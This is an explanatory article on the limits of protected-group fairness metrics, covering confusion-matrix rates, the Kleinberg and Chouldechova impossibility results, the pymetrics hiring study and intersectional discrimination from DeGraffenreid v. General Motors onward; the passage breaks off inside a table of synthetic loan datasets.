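# The limits of fairness metrics built on protected groups

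## What do group fairness metrics measure, and why do they use protected groups?

A group fairness metric is a number that compares how a decision system treats two or more groups of people on average. Employers, lenders, courts and hospitals use these systems to help decide whom to interview, lend to, detain or treat. Fairness auditors usually compute a few of these metrics for groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination.

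Researchers were already debating how to measure the fairness of employment and educational tests in the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, but the debate had mostly stopped by the end of the 1970s. It resumed in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict which defendants will reoffend, and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. Researchers have since proposed many metrics, most of which are simple arithmetic on four counts. Much of the criticism of these metrics concerns what an average over a legally recognised group leaves out, and is hard to follow without the definitions.

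### From a score to four counts

An employer with 200 applicants might use a model to give each one a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the applicant is qualified. The employer turns these scores into decisions by picking a threshold, such as 0.6, and interviewing everyone above it. Each applicant is either qualified or not, and either interviewed or not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table of these outcomes is called a confusion matrix.

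Suppose group A has 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and group B has 100 applicants, 20 of them qualified. The employer's decisions come out like this:

| Cell | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): qualified, selected | 40 | 16 |
| False negatives (FN): qualified, rejected | 10 | 4 |
| False positives (FP): unqualified, selected | 10 | 16 |
| True negatives (TN): unqualified, rejected | 40 | 64 |

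"Positive" means that the person has the outcome the model is designed to predict, even if that outcome is bad. For a court, the positive outcome is a new offence, and a false positive is a defendant whom the court wrongly treats as dangerous.

Five rates follow from the cells:

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 0.50 | 0.32 |
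| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Each of the common metrics demands that one or two of these rates be equal across groups. Write G for a person's group, Y = 1 for "qualified" and D = 1 for "selected". Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, is equality of selection rates:

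P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The employer fails it, with selection rates of 0.50 and 0.32. US employment practice compares the same rates using the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For group B, this is 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, give the example of a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 67/90, or 74%, so the practice fails the rule.

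Practitioners also ask whether the gap is statistically significant, since a low ratio among a handful of applicants may be due to chance. With 100 people in each group, a standard test of the difference between 50% and 32% gives a z-score of about 2.6, above the conventional cut-off of 1.96. The employer therefore shows adverse impact under both the four-fifths rule and the significance test. Raghavan and Kim observe that many computer scientists use the four-fifths ratio to measure whether a tool complies with anti-discrimination law. But the regulation qualifies the rule with the word "generally", so the ratio alone may not settle whether a tool complies.

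Equalised odds compares people who have the same true outcome. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The employer passes because a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of an interview in either group, and an unqualified applicant has a 20% chance. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced this criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), reasoning that a decision may vary with group membership only as far as the true outcome does. The criterion rules out a model that works well only for the majority, but always allows one that makes no mistakes.

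Demographic parity has no such link to accuracy. An employer with perfect foresight would select 50 people from A and 20 from B, for an impact ratio of 0.40, which is worse than the 0.64 of the employer who makes mistakes. This counts against demographic parity only if the record of who is "qualified" is right. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, point out that demographic parity does not use the true outcome and so suits cases where nobody knows it or can trust it. If past managers marked good workers from group B as poor ones, a model that reproduces their verdicts exactly will pass equalised odds and repeat their bias.

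Calibration starts from the score. Among people who receive a score of 70%, about 70% should turn out to be qualified, and calibration within groups requires this of each group separately. With S for the score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g

For a yes-or-no decision, the nearest equivalent is predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive values, meaning that the same share of selected people must be qualified in each group. The example fails this test because 80% of the people the employer selects from group A are qualified, compared with 50% from group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan explained in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that when scores mean different things for different groups, whoever uses them has a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently. A hiring manager who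 notices the gap in the example has a reason to discount every recommended candidate from group B, including the 16 who are qualified.

### Why the metrics cannot all hold

So the same 200 decisions satisfy equalised odds but violate both demographic parity and predictive parity. A better model generally does not fix this unless it makes no errors. The proofs are in two papers from the months after the ProPublica investigation.

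Kleinberg and colleagues considered three conditions for risk scores. The scores must be calibrated within groups, the average score of qualified people must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of unqualified people. The last two conditions extend equalised odds from decisions to scores. The researchers proved that scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, meaning that the available information determines every person's outcome with certainty.

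The proof is short enough to run on the example. Let x be the average score of an unqualified person and y the average score of a qualified one; by the second and third conditions these are the same in both groups. Calibration forces the scores in each group to add up to the number of qualified people in it. That gives one equation per group:

Group A: 50x + 50y = 50

Group B: 80x + 20y = 20

The first reduces to x + y = 1 and the second to 4x + y = 1. The only solution to both is x = 0 and y = 1, so every unqualified person must have a score of 0 and every qualified person a score of 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions. One is to give everybody the base rate as a score, which meets all three conditions but doesn't help choose anyone. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions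 only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached the parallel result for yes-or-no classifications through an identity that holds within any group. With p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

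For group A the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, and for group B it is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8. Both equal 0.2, the false positive rate in each group. If the PPV is the same in both groups while p differs, at least one of the two error rates must differ too. Suppose the employer requires that 80% of selected people be qualified in both groups, and still selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each. The false positive rate in group B then drops from 0.20 to 0.05. An unqualified applicant from A becomes four times as likely to get an interview as one from B, and the impact ratio falls to 0.40.

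The two results have slightly different conditions. Chouldechova's identity produces no conflict when PPV is 1. For example, an employer who selects 40 qualified people from A, 16 from B and nobody unqualified has equal error rates and equal predictive values despite unequal base rates. Prediction is still imperfect, because 14 qualified people are rejected. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still holds in this case, because its calibration condition also covers rejections. Among the rejected, 10 of 60 are qualified in A and 4 of 84 in B, so a rejected applicant from A is more likely to be qualified. Few selection systems avoid false positives altogether, and in those that don't, unequal base rates are enough to cause the conflict.

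COMPAS was such a case. ProPublica had found that about 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend received a higher-risk label, against about 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the scores satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both findings. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. With those base rates and equal PPV and FNR, the identity gives a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The observed gap was wider because the tool also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants. Raising the cut-off for "high risk", as some of ProPublica's critics suggested, still left a significant imbalance.

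Demographic parity has its own quarrel with the other criteria. A group's selection rate is a mixture of its true positive rate and its false positive rate, weighted by the base rate:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If TPR and FPR are each equal across groups but p differs, selection rates can match only if TPR equals FPR, meaning that qualified and unqualified people have the same chance of being selected, as in a lottery. Group B in the example has only 20 qualified applicants, so if the employer interviewed 50 people from each group, at least 30 of those from group B would be unqualified.

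Kleinberg and colleagues stress that these limits apply to human decision-makers as well as software. A developer who keeps calibration has to accept unequal error rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro drop calibration and can then equalise both error rates. The mathematics does not rank these criteria, so the choice depends on what harm a mistake does and who suffers it. An applicant who was wrongly turned down will look at error rates, while an employer deciding how far to rely on a recommendation will care more about predictive value.

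### Where the list of groups comes from

In these formulas, G can be any attribute, even left-handedness or postcode, but auditors choose it from anti-discrimination law. In the United States, the core list comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, gives that list as race, color, religion, sex and national origin, the grounds on which Title VII bars employment discrimination. Congress extended the protection piecemeal, and a 2026 regulatory statement by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) names separate statutes on age, disability, genetic information and the needs of pregnant workers. For the European Union, Grazioso and colleagues trace the protected grounds to Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article 21 of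 the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter's list is longer and includes language, property and birth. These lists reflect what legislatures decided to forbid at particular times, and they differ between jurisdictions.

The law also supplied the form of the comparison. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employment practice that disproportionately excludes minority candidates can be illegal whatever the employer intended. Congress wrote this doctrine, called disparate impact, into statute in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. Lawyers arguing these cases compare outcomes between groups,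 as group fairness metrics do.

Grazioso and colleagues say this resemblance is one reason group metrics dominate the field, but they warn against treating it as equivalence. A disparity alone does not amount to discrimination, though in EU law it can shift the burden of proof to the employer. Discrimination can also occur when selection rates are equal.

The U.S. position is now unsettled. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional because they pressure employers into racial discrimination. The next month the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. By October the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawing the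 guidelines would not repeal the 1991 statute, and anyone could still compute the impact ratio.

The other reason for the metrics' success is that they are easy to compute. Demographic parity needs two columns of data, one for the decision and one for the group. Equalised odds and calibration also need a column for the true outcome, and calibration uses the score where there is one. None of these metrics requires anyone to judge which individuals are similar. The data do not contain that judgement, but the main rival idea, that a system should treat similar people similarly, depends on it. Grazioso and colleagues cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that the principle of treating like cases alike is empty until someone decides which similarities matter. Protected groups let researchers start from categories that legislatures had already chosen. Outcome data are hard to get,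 though. An employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so an audit of real hiring often has to rely on selection rates.

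## How can a system pass a group audit and still harm members of the group?

An employer can meet any target for selection rates and still make careless or hostile choices about individuals. Meeting targets for calibration or error rates doesn't rule out such choices either. The fullest evidence from a deployed system concerns pymetrics, a company whose hiring models passed a test when auditors pooled all the applicants but failed the same test at 82 individual positions.

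### Equal numbers of the wrong people

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and an employer interviews 40 qualified people from A and 40 unqualified people from B. Both selection rates are 40%, so the impact ratio is 1, yet none of the 50 qualified people in B gets an interview.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes how a malicious employer could pass a group audit while deliberately picking unqualified members of a protected group, to build a bad track record that would justify rejecting the group later. The paper calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. An employer who picks members of the group at random to reach the required number may build the same bad record without meaning to. In practice, certain firms that are audited on whether they interview enough minority candidates apparently take less care to invite the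 strongest ones.

A system can also harm members of a group by ignoring group membership. In another example from Dwork and colleagues, the most talented students in a minority culture go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the majority culture the reverse is true. An organisation that looks for talent among economics graduates will then select the most talented majority students and the less talented minority students, even if it takes equal shares of both groups. They attribute the error to treating the same degree as equal evidence of talent in both cultures.

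Parity for a group does not guarantee parity for subgroups within it. Suppose an advertising network sorts 1,000 people into categories. Of these, 100 are HIV-positive, including 5 with AIDS. The network puts those 5 into a category with 45 of the 900 HIV-negative people. The category holds 5% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity for HIV status. But an advertiser who refuses to deal with anyone in it excludes every person with AIDS while losing only 5% of its HIV-negative customers. The numbers are invented, but Dwork and colleagues describe this scheme.

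"Fairness Through Awareness" accepts that statistical parity is desirable in some cases but argues that it is insufficient, and proposes requiring a system to treat similar people similarly. Equalised odds would expose an employer who interviews 40 of the 50 qualified people in group A but only unqualified people from group B, because the true positive rate is 0.8 in A and 0 in B. But hiring records seldom show who was qualified. Even where they do, an employer who interviews 40 of the 50 qualified people in each group can choose those 40 on any grounds without changing the true positive rate.

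### Calibrated scores that ignore most of the evidence

A designer can also get around calibration, even though it ties scores to what people actually do. Calibration only constrains the average outcome among people who share a score, and the designer decides which people share a score.

Suppose a group has 100 loan applicants. Fifty have good credit records, and 45 of those would repay. The other 50 have poor records, and 25 of them would repay. A bank that reads the records would score the two halves at 90% and 50%. A bank that ignores the records can give all 100 people a score of 70%, which is perfectly calibrated because 70 of them would repay. If this bank lends only to people who score above 75%, it turns everyone down, including 50 people with a 90% chance of repaying.

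Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, to show how calibrated scores can still discriminate. They imagine a bank that wants to avoid Black customers and bases its scores on zip code alone. If Black and white applicants from the same zip code default about equally often, the scores are calibrated for both races. If Black applicants also tend to live in zip codes with high default rates, the bank can refuse nearly all of them and cite its calibrated scores as justification. The bank loses money by doing so because it turns away creditworthy people. An inexperienced designer who leaves out useful predictors can produce the same result without intending to discriminate.

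Averaging of this kind pulls a group's scores towards the group's mean, which can help or hurt the group. If the average white defendant is low-risk, a court tool that averages only white defendants' scores will ensure that the court detains none of them.

Making a model less accurate for one group can equalize error rates between groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel used the COMPAS data from Broward County to build their own model of violent reoffending, and assumed that a court would detain anyone with a risk above 25%. As with COMPAS itself, the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. The researchers then blurred the scores of Black defendants by merging larger and larger sets of low-risk and high-risk people and giving everyone in each set its average score. The two groups' false positive rates became equal only when the model's AUC for Black defendants had dropped from 0.76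 to 0.57. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend, so random scores would give 0.5. A court using the blurred scores would pass a test of equal false positive rates, but the Black defendants it detained would be "simply unlucky", in the researchers' words, rather than the riskiest.

An auditor who also looked at selection rates would immediately catch the problem in the lending example, since one group gets no loans. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. To find out whether the designer of a calibrated score left out useful information, an auditor needs that information.

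### Gaps that vanish when jobs are pooled

Auditors also have to decide which decisions to count together. Suppose one employer fills two jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.57 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.57 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and each gap has a z-score of about 4.3, so neither is plausibly due to chance. But when the two jobs are pooled, the groups' selection rates are equal. A member of B who wanted job 1 gains nothing from the employer's preference for B in job 2.

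Pooled selection rates can also match when every job disfavours the same group. Suppose an employer selects 80% of applicants from group A and 60% from group B for a warehouse job, and 40% from A and 20% from B for an office job. Each group has 400 applicants. If 300 people from B apply for the warehouse job and 100 for the office job, and the numbers are reversed for A, the employer selects 200 people from each group. B has a lower selection rate for both jobs, but the pooled impact ratio is 1 because most of its members applied for the job that was easier to get.

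### The pymetrics study

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using data from pymetrics, which screens applicants for large employers. The company gave them records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under their agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

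Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5, an average of 58.2% of applicants per position. Employers make the final choice, but because positions receive an average of 2,404 applications, the researchers think an employer will very likely reject anyone the model does not recommend.

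Earlier audits had found nothing alarming. The auditing firm BABL AI audited the platform under New York City's bias-audit law, using pymetrics's own test results for 2022, pooled across many jobs and employers. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) reports selection rates of 50.7% for Black applicants and 55.4% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.915, and an overall "PASS". The calculation omitted 200,486 applicants of unknown race and gender, and the firm said it was not certifying the model as free of bias.

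Bommasani and colleagues found a similar result when they pooled their own data. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold.

They then tested each position separately, which is how the federal guidelines apply the rule. They used only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and applied both the four-fifths rule and the significance test. Because hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms by chance, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Of the 772 positions with enough data for Black applicants, 136 showed adverse impact before the correction and 82 (10.62%) did after it.

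These positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all applications from that group, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. A smaller share of positions, 5.32%, had adverse impact on Asian applicants, but those positions received 115,317 applications from Asian applicants, or 14.74% of that group's total. If the models had recommended each group at the rate of the most selected group in each of these positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

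Grouping positions by occupation did not bring most of the disparities to light either. The figures for Black applicants were:

| Occupation | Positions tested | Average impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 8 | 0.65 | 25.0% |
| Legal | 11 | 0.82 | 18.2% |
| Computer and mathematical | 48 | 0.81 | 16.7% |
| Management | 34 | 0.87 | 14.7% |
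| Business and financial | 115 | 0.83 | 13.9% |
| Office support | 41 | 0.83 | 7.3% |
| Sales | 64 | 0.94 | 3.1% |
| All positions, including other and unclassified | 772 | 0.84 | 10.6% |

Only architecture and engineering has an average below 0.8, and that average is based on eight positions. An auditor who checked the average for each occupation would have passed computing jobs, even though one in six computing positions had adverse impact.

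Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, illustrates how pooling hides this with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Bana said in an interview (Smith's *Q&A*, 2026) that this was roughly what they found. But the study's tables make such an even balance unlikely, because only 4 of 877 positions showed adverse impact against white applicants after the correction. Large gaps in favour of Black applicants must have been rare, or confined to positions with too few applicants to test. Much of the masking probably came from the many positions with small gaps, which diluted the large ones, and from differences in where each group applied.

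It is also unclear why the models produced these gaps. The company says it tries to remove bias from each model before use, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that seven models had been through this step. Perhaps the people who later applied differed from those in the company's tests. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games stands in for race, and she suspects that the employees whose play trained the models were not very diverse. She told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

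About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted both the positions with adverse impact and the people who applied to them. That is reasonable for the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because people who disclose their race may differ from people who don't. Many of the applicants also lived outside the United States, and the four-fifths rule has no legal force in other countries. The researchers could not tell how well the models predicted job performance, or whether pymetrics could have built less discriminatory models that worked as well.

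### The same people rejected everywhere

Testing each position separately still does not show what happens to a person who applies for several. Suppose two employers each reject half of their applicants from every group. If they decide independently, a quarter of the people who apply to both will be rejected twice. If they use the same model and the same data, half will. Each employer's selection rates and impact ratios are the same in both cases, so a group audit of each employer would not reveal the difference.

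Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on similar ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan gave the first formal account of it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They showed that employers who share an algorithm can end up with weaker staff overall, even if it is more accurate on each case than the separate methods it replaces, because they all pass over the good candidates it underrates. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and others considered the applicants and predicted that systems with shared components would fail the same people more often.

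Bommasani and colleagues checked this using data from pymetrics. The company stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any other application within 330 days, so a second employer judges the applicant on the same results. The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company. Few applicants were assessed by the same model twice, but different models often weighed the same game results in similar ways.

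Systemic rejection here means rejection from every position a person applied to, counting "do not recommend" as a rejection. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of people who applied to exactly ten. The 10% figure is more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people, while the 4% figure represents about 20 of only 522 people.

Some people will get nothing but rejections by bad luck, so the researchers needed a baseline. They asked how often it would happen if each position kept its selection rate but decided independently of the others. With s₁ to sₖ as the selection rates of the k positions that a person applied to:

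P(k rejections) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If one applicant is rejected by firms X, Y and Z, the baseline is the chance that the three firms would reject three different people picked at random, one for each firm. The average rejection rate in the data is 41.8%, which gives a baseline of about 3% for four positions and 0.02% for ten. These figures are rough because positions vary in how selective they are. The researchers' baseline uses the positions each person actually chose, and the observed rate of rejection from every position was significantly above it at every number of applications.

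Bommasani and colleagues then ran the same comparison on hiring data from employers with no single vendor in common. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021 and recorded which ones got a call back. No résumé went to several employers in the same form, so Bommasani and colleagues treated two résumés as one person if they matched on name, race, gender and several other traits. The results were close to what would be expected if employers decided independently, with no statistically significant difference overall. Among profiles with four applications, 28.9% got no call back, against an expected 33.3%. Among those with ten, it was 3.2% against 6.4%.

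This comparison is weaker than it looks because independence is a strict standard that treats applicants as interchangeable. If some people are better suited to most of the jobs they apply for, sensible employers with nothing in common will tend to agree about them, and rejections will cluster. Kline and his colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, which left employers with little difference in quality to agree on. The pymetrics applicants were real people who presumably differed in quality. Bommasani and colleagues have no measure of applicant quality and acknowledge that this affects their finding. The data show that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering comes from the shared vendor.

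Another possibility was that these people had applied for the wrong jobs. Because an algorithm gives the same result for the same data, the researchers could test how applicants would have done if they had applied for other jobs. They picked 1,000 applicants at random, and pymetrics ran their data through 495 models, which gave usable results for 939 applicants. None of them failed every model. The one with the fewest recommendations got them from 52 models, or 11%.

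Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each applicant, they listed the models that shared at least one applicant with the models that had assessed that person. The lists averaged 145 models. They then simulated applications to models drawn at random from each list. It took 25 applications per person for the share of applicants who got only rejections to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

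The simulation is evidence against the vendor having blacklisted anyone outright. But the 0.1% is an average, and the applicant with 52 recommendations would still have about a 6% chance of getting none after applying to 25 models drawn at random from all 495. A recommendation also only puts an application in front of a human recruiter, so getting an interview takes more applications.

Philosophers disagree about whether systemic rejection is unfair when the algorithm is accurate. Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the study, and Deborah Hellman argue that it is. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) takes up their argument and describes monoculture as a bottleneck that can keep the same people from many opportunities at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture raises the risk of such exclusion, and finds it a stronger objection that a single algorithm wastes information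 that several different ones would uncover. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites a model of job matching in which monoculture can leave firms worse off and applicants better off on average, though a minority of applicants could still lose every time.

It is not known how common the problem is outside pymetrics. The study covers one vendor, whose games may behave differently from software that screens résumés. The data also end in December 2022, a few months after the company changed hands, so they provide little evidence about the models in use today. Repeating the study elsewhere would require records that follow the same person across employers. The annual workforce reports that American companies file with the EEOC contain only anonymous totals, and vendors rarely let outsiders see their data.

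## What happens to people who belong to several protected groups at once?

Most group audits examine one protected attribute at a time, comparing women with men and then Black applicants with white applicants. Both comparisons include Black women, but each mixes them with people whom the system may treat quite differently. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named this problem intersectionality. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) bases the argument on three employment lawsuits, of which *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* is the best known.

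### The General Motors case

Until May 1970, General Motors kept women off the assembly line at its car plant in St. Louis, except in a "cushion room" that made seats and upholstery, where none of the women was Black. Before 1970 the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). The plant hired only 17 Black women for production work from 1970 to 1972, and another 137 in 1973.

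In January 1974, during a recession, the company cut about a quarter of its workforce, from 8,561 to 6,378, under a "last hired, first fired" rule agreed with the union. Of the 155 or so Black women who worked there, only one, a janitor, kept her job.

Five of the women sued, arguing that the seniority rule prolonged the effects of past discrimination. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), Judge Wangelin ended the case without a trial. He ruled that the women could sue over race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both".

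Wangelin then considered the sex and race claims separately. He noted that General Motors had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and concluded that the seniority rule could not be perpetuating past exclusion of women. Crenshaw points out that those women were white. He wanted to merge the race claim with another lawsuit against the company, but the judge in that lawsuit refused, so Wangelin dismissed the race claim too. According to Crenshaw, the other lawsuit did not address the seniority system. As a result, the trial court never examined how the company had treated Black women compared with everyone else.

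The appeal judges wrote that they did not "subscribe entirely" to this reasoning. After two new Supreme Court rulings, they revived part of the case and upheld the rest of the ruling on other grounds. Some other courts at the time accepted combined claims.

Wangelin worried that recognising Black women as a class would lead to endless new classes, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Crenshaw replies in a footnote that white men who allege reverse discrimination also combine race and sex, since the employer they accuse usually hires white women and Black men. She found no court that had rejected their claims for combining the two.

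In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, another case Crenshaw discusses, a court made the opposite mistake. Moore said that the company had passed her over for promotion. Between 1976 and 1979, Black women never held more than 2.2% of its first-level supervisory posts, and they held none of the jobs in its top five labour grades. Because Moore had complained as a Black woman, the court would not let her represent all women, so she could not use the much larger statistics on women as a whole. The statistics on Black women covered so few people that two more promotions to supervisor would have brought the number up to what one would expect by chance, and the court found no proof of disparate impact. Auditors of algorithms have the same difficulty when only a few people share a combination of attributes.

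Crenshaw admits that she may seem inconsistent in criticizing one court for treating Black women as the same as other women and another for treating them as too different. In response, she compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a car from any direction, or several cars at once, can cause an accident. A Black woman may suffer the discrimination that white women suffer, the discrimination that Black men suffer, or both added together. She may also suffer discrimination directed at Black women in particular, which Crenshaw distinguishes from the sum of the other two.

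### Fair on each attribute, unfair on the combination

Michael Kearns and colleagues, in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), gave the standard toy example of how single-attribute audits fail. A classifier accepts Black men and white women and rejects everybody else. With 100 people in each combination, the results are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
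| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a classifier accepts every Black man and white woman but rejects every Black woman and white man. If these four groups are the same size, the impact ratio is 1 for both sex and race. Error rates don't reveal the problem either. If half the people in each group are qualified, the true and false positive rates are both 50% for men, women, Black people and white people, so the classifier satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity on each attribute. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and designed an algorithm that searches for it across many subgroups.

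Real gaps rarely cancel so neatly. A more realistic employer might select 60% of white men, 50% of white women, 50% of Black men and 20% of Black women. Among white applicants, being a woman lowers the chance of selection by 10 points. Among men, being Black lowers it by 10 points. If the two disadvantages simply added up, Black women would have a selection rate of 60 − 10 − 10 = 40%. Their actual rate is 20%, so they carry a further 20-point disadvantage that neither attribute accounts for. Statisticians call this an interaction, and compute it from the four rates:

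interaction = P(Black women) − P(Black men) − P(white women) + P(white men)

= 20 − 50 − 50 + 60 = −20 points

If the rate for Black women were 40%, the interaction would be zero and the disadvantage additive. The distinction affects the remedy. Suppose the employer finds and removes whatever lowers the rate for women by 10 points and whatever lowers the rate for Black applicants by 10 points. In the additive case, the rate for Black women rises to 60%, the same as for white men. In the non-additive case, it rises only to 40%, because something specific to Black women is still lowering it.

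Single-attribute audits can miss additive harm and flag non-additive harm. Suppose that white men, white women, Black men and Black women form four groups of equal size. In the additive case, the employer selects 55% of men and 45% of women, an impact ratio of 0.82, and the ratio for race is the same. Both pass the four-fifths rule, although the ratio of Black women to white men is only 0.67. In the non-additive case, the employer selects 55% of men and 35% of women, a ratio of 0.64, so the audit flags the difference. That result would mislead readers, however, because white women are selected at nearly the same rate as white men.

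Whether the impact ratios signal a problem depends on how many Black women apply. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants: 320 white men, 480 white women, 180 Black men and 20 Black women, with the same four selection rates. The employer now selects 56.4% of men and 48.8% of women, and 54% of white applicants and 47% of Black applicants. Both impact ratios are about 0.87. Black women are still a third as likely as white men to be selected, but there are too few of them to lower the average for women or for Black applicants by much.

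Whether a disadvantage counts as additive can also depend on the scale. Suppose the rates are 90% for white men, 80% for white women and 80% for Black men. Subtracting percentage points predicts 70% for Black women, while combining odds, as many statistical models do, predicts 64%. An actual rate of 67% would be an extra disadvantage compared with the first prediction and a small advantage compared with the second. In the main example both methods predict 40%, so the conclusion holds on either scale.

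### Whether current metrics separate the two

Computer scientists have proposed several metrics for intersectional fairness, most of which compare outcomes across combinations of attributes. In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, Kanubala and Valera (2025) tested whether these metrics can distinguish additive from non-additive discrimination. They created their own data for the test because nobody knows the true sources of bias in real data.

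They generated five sets of 10,000 fictitious loan applications. Each applicant had a sex, a race, an education, an income and savings, and asked for a loan of a certain size and length. The researchers then set three numbers that controlled how strongly the decision depended on sex, on race and on the two together:

| Dataset | Sex | Race | Sex and race together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
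| Single attribute | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Interaction only | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Both kinds | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 |

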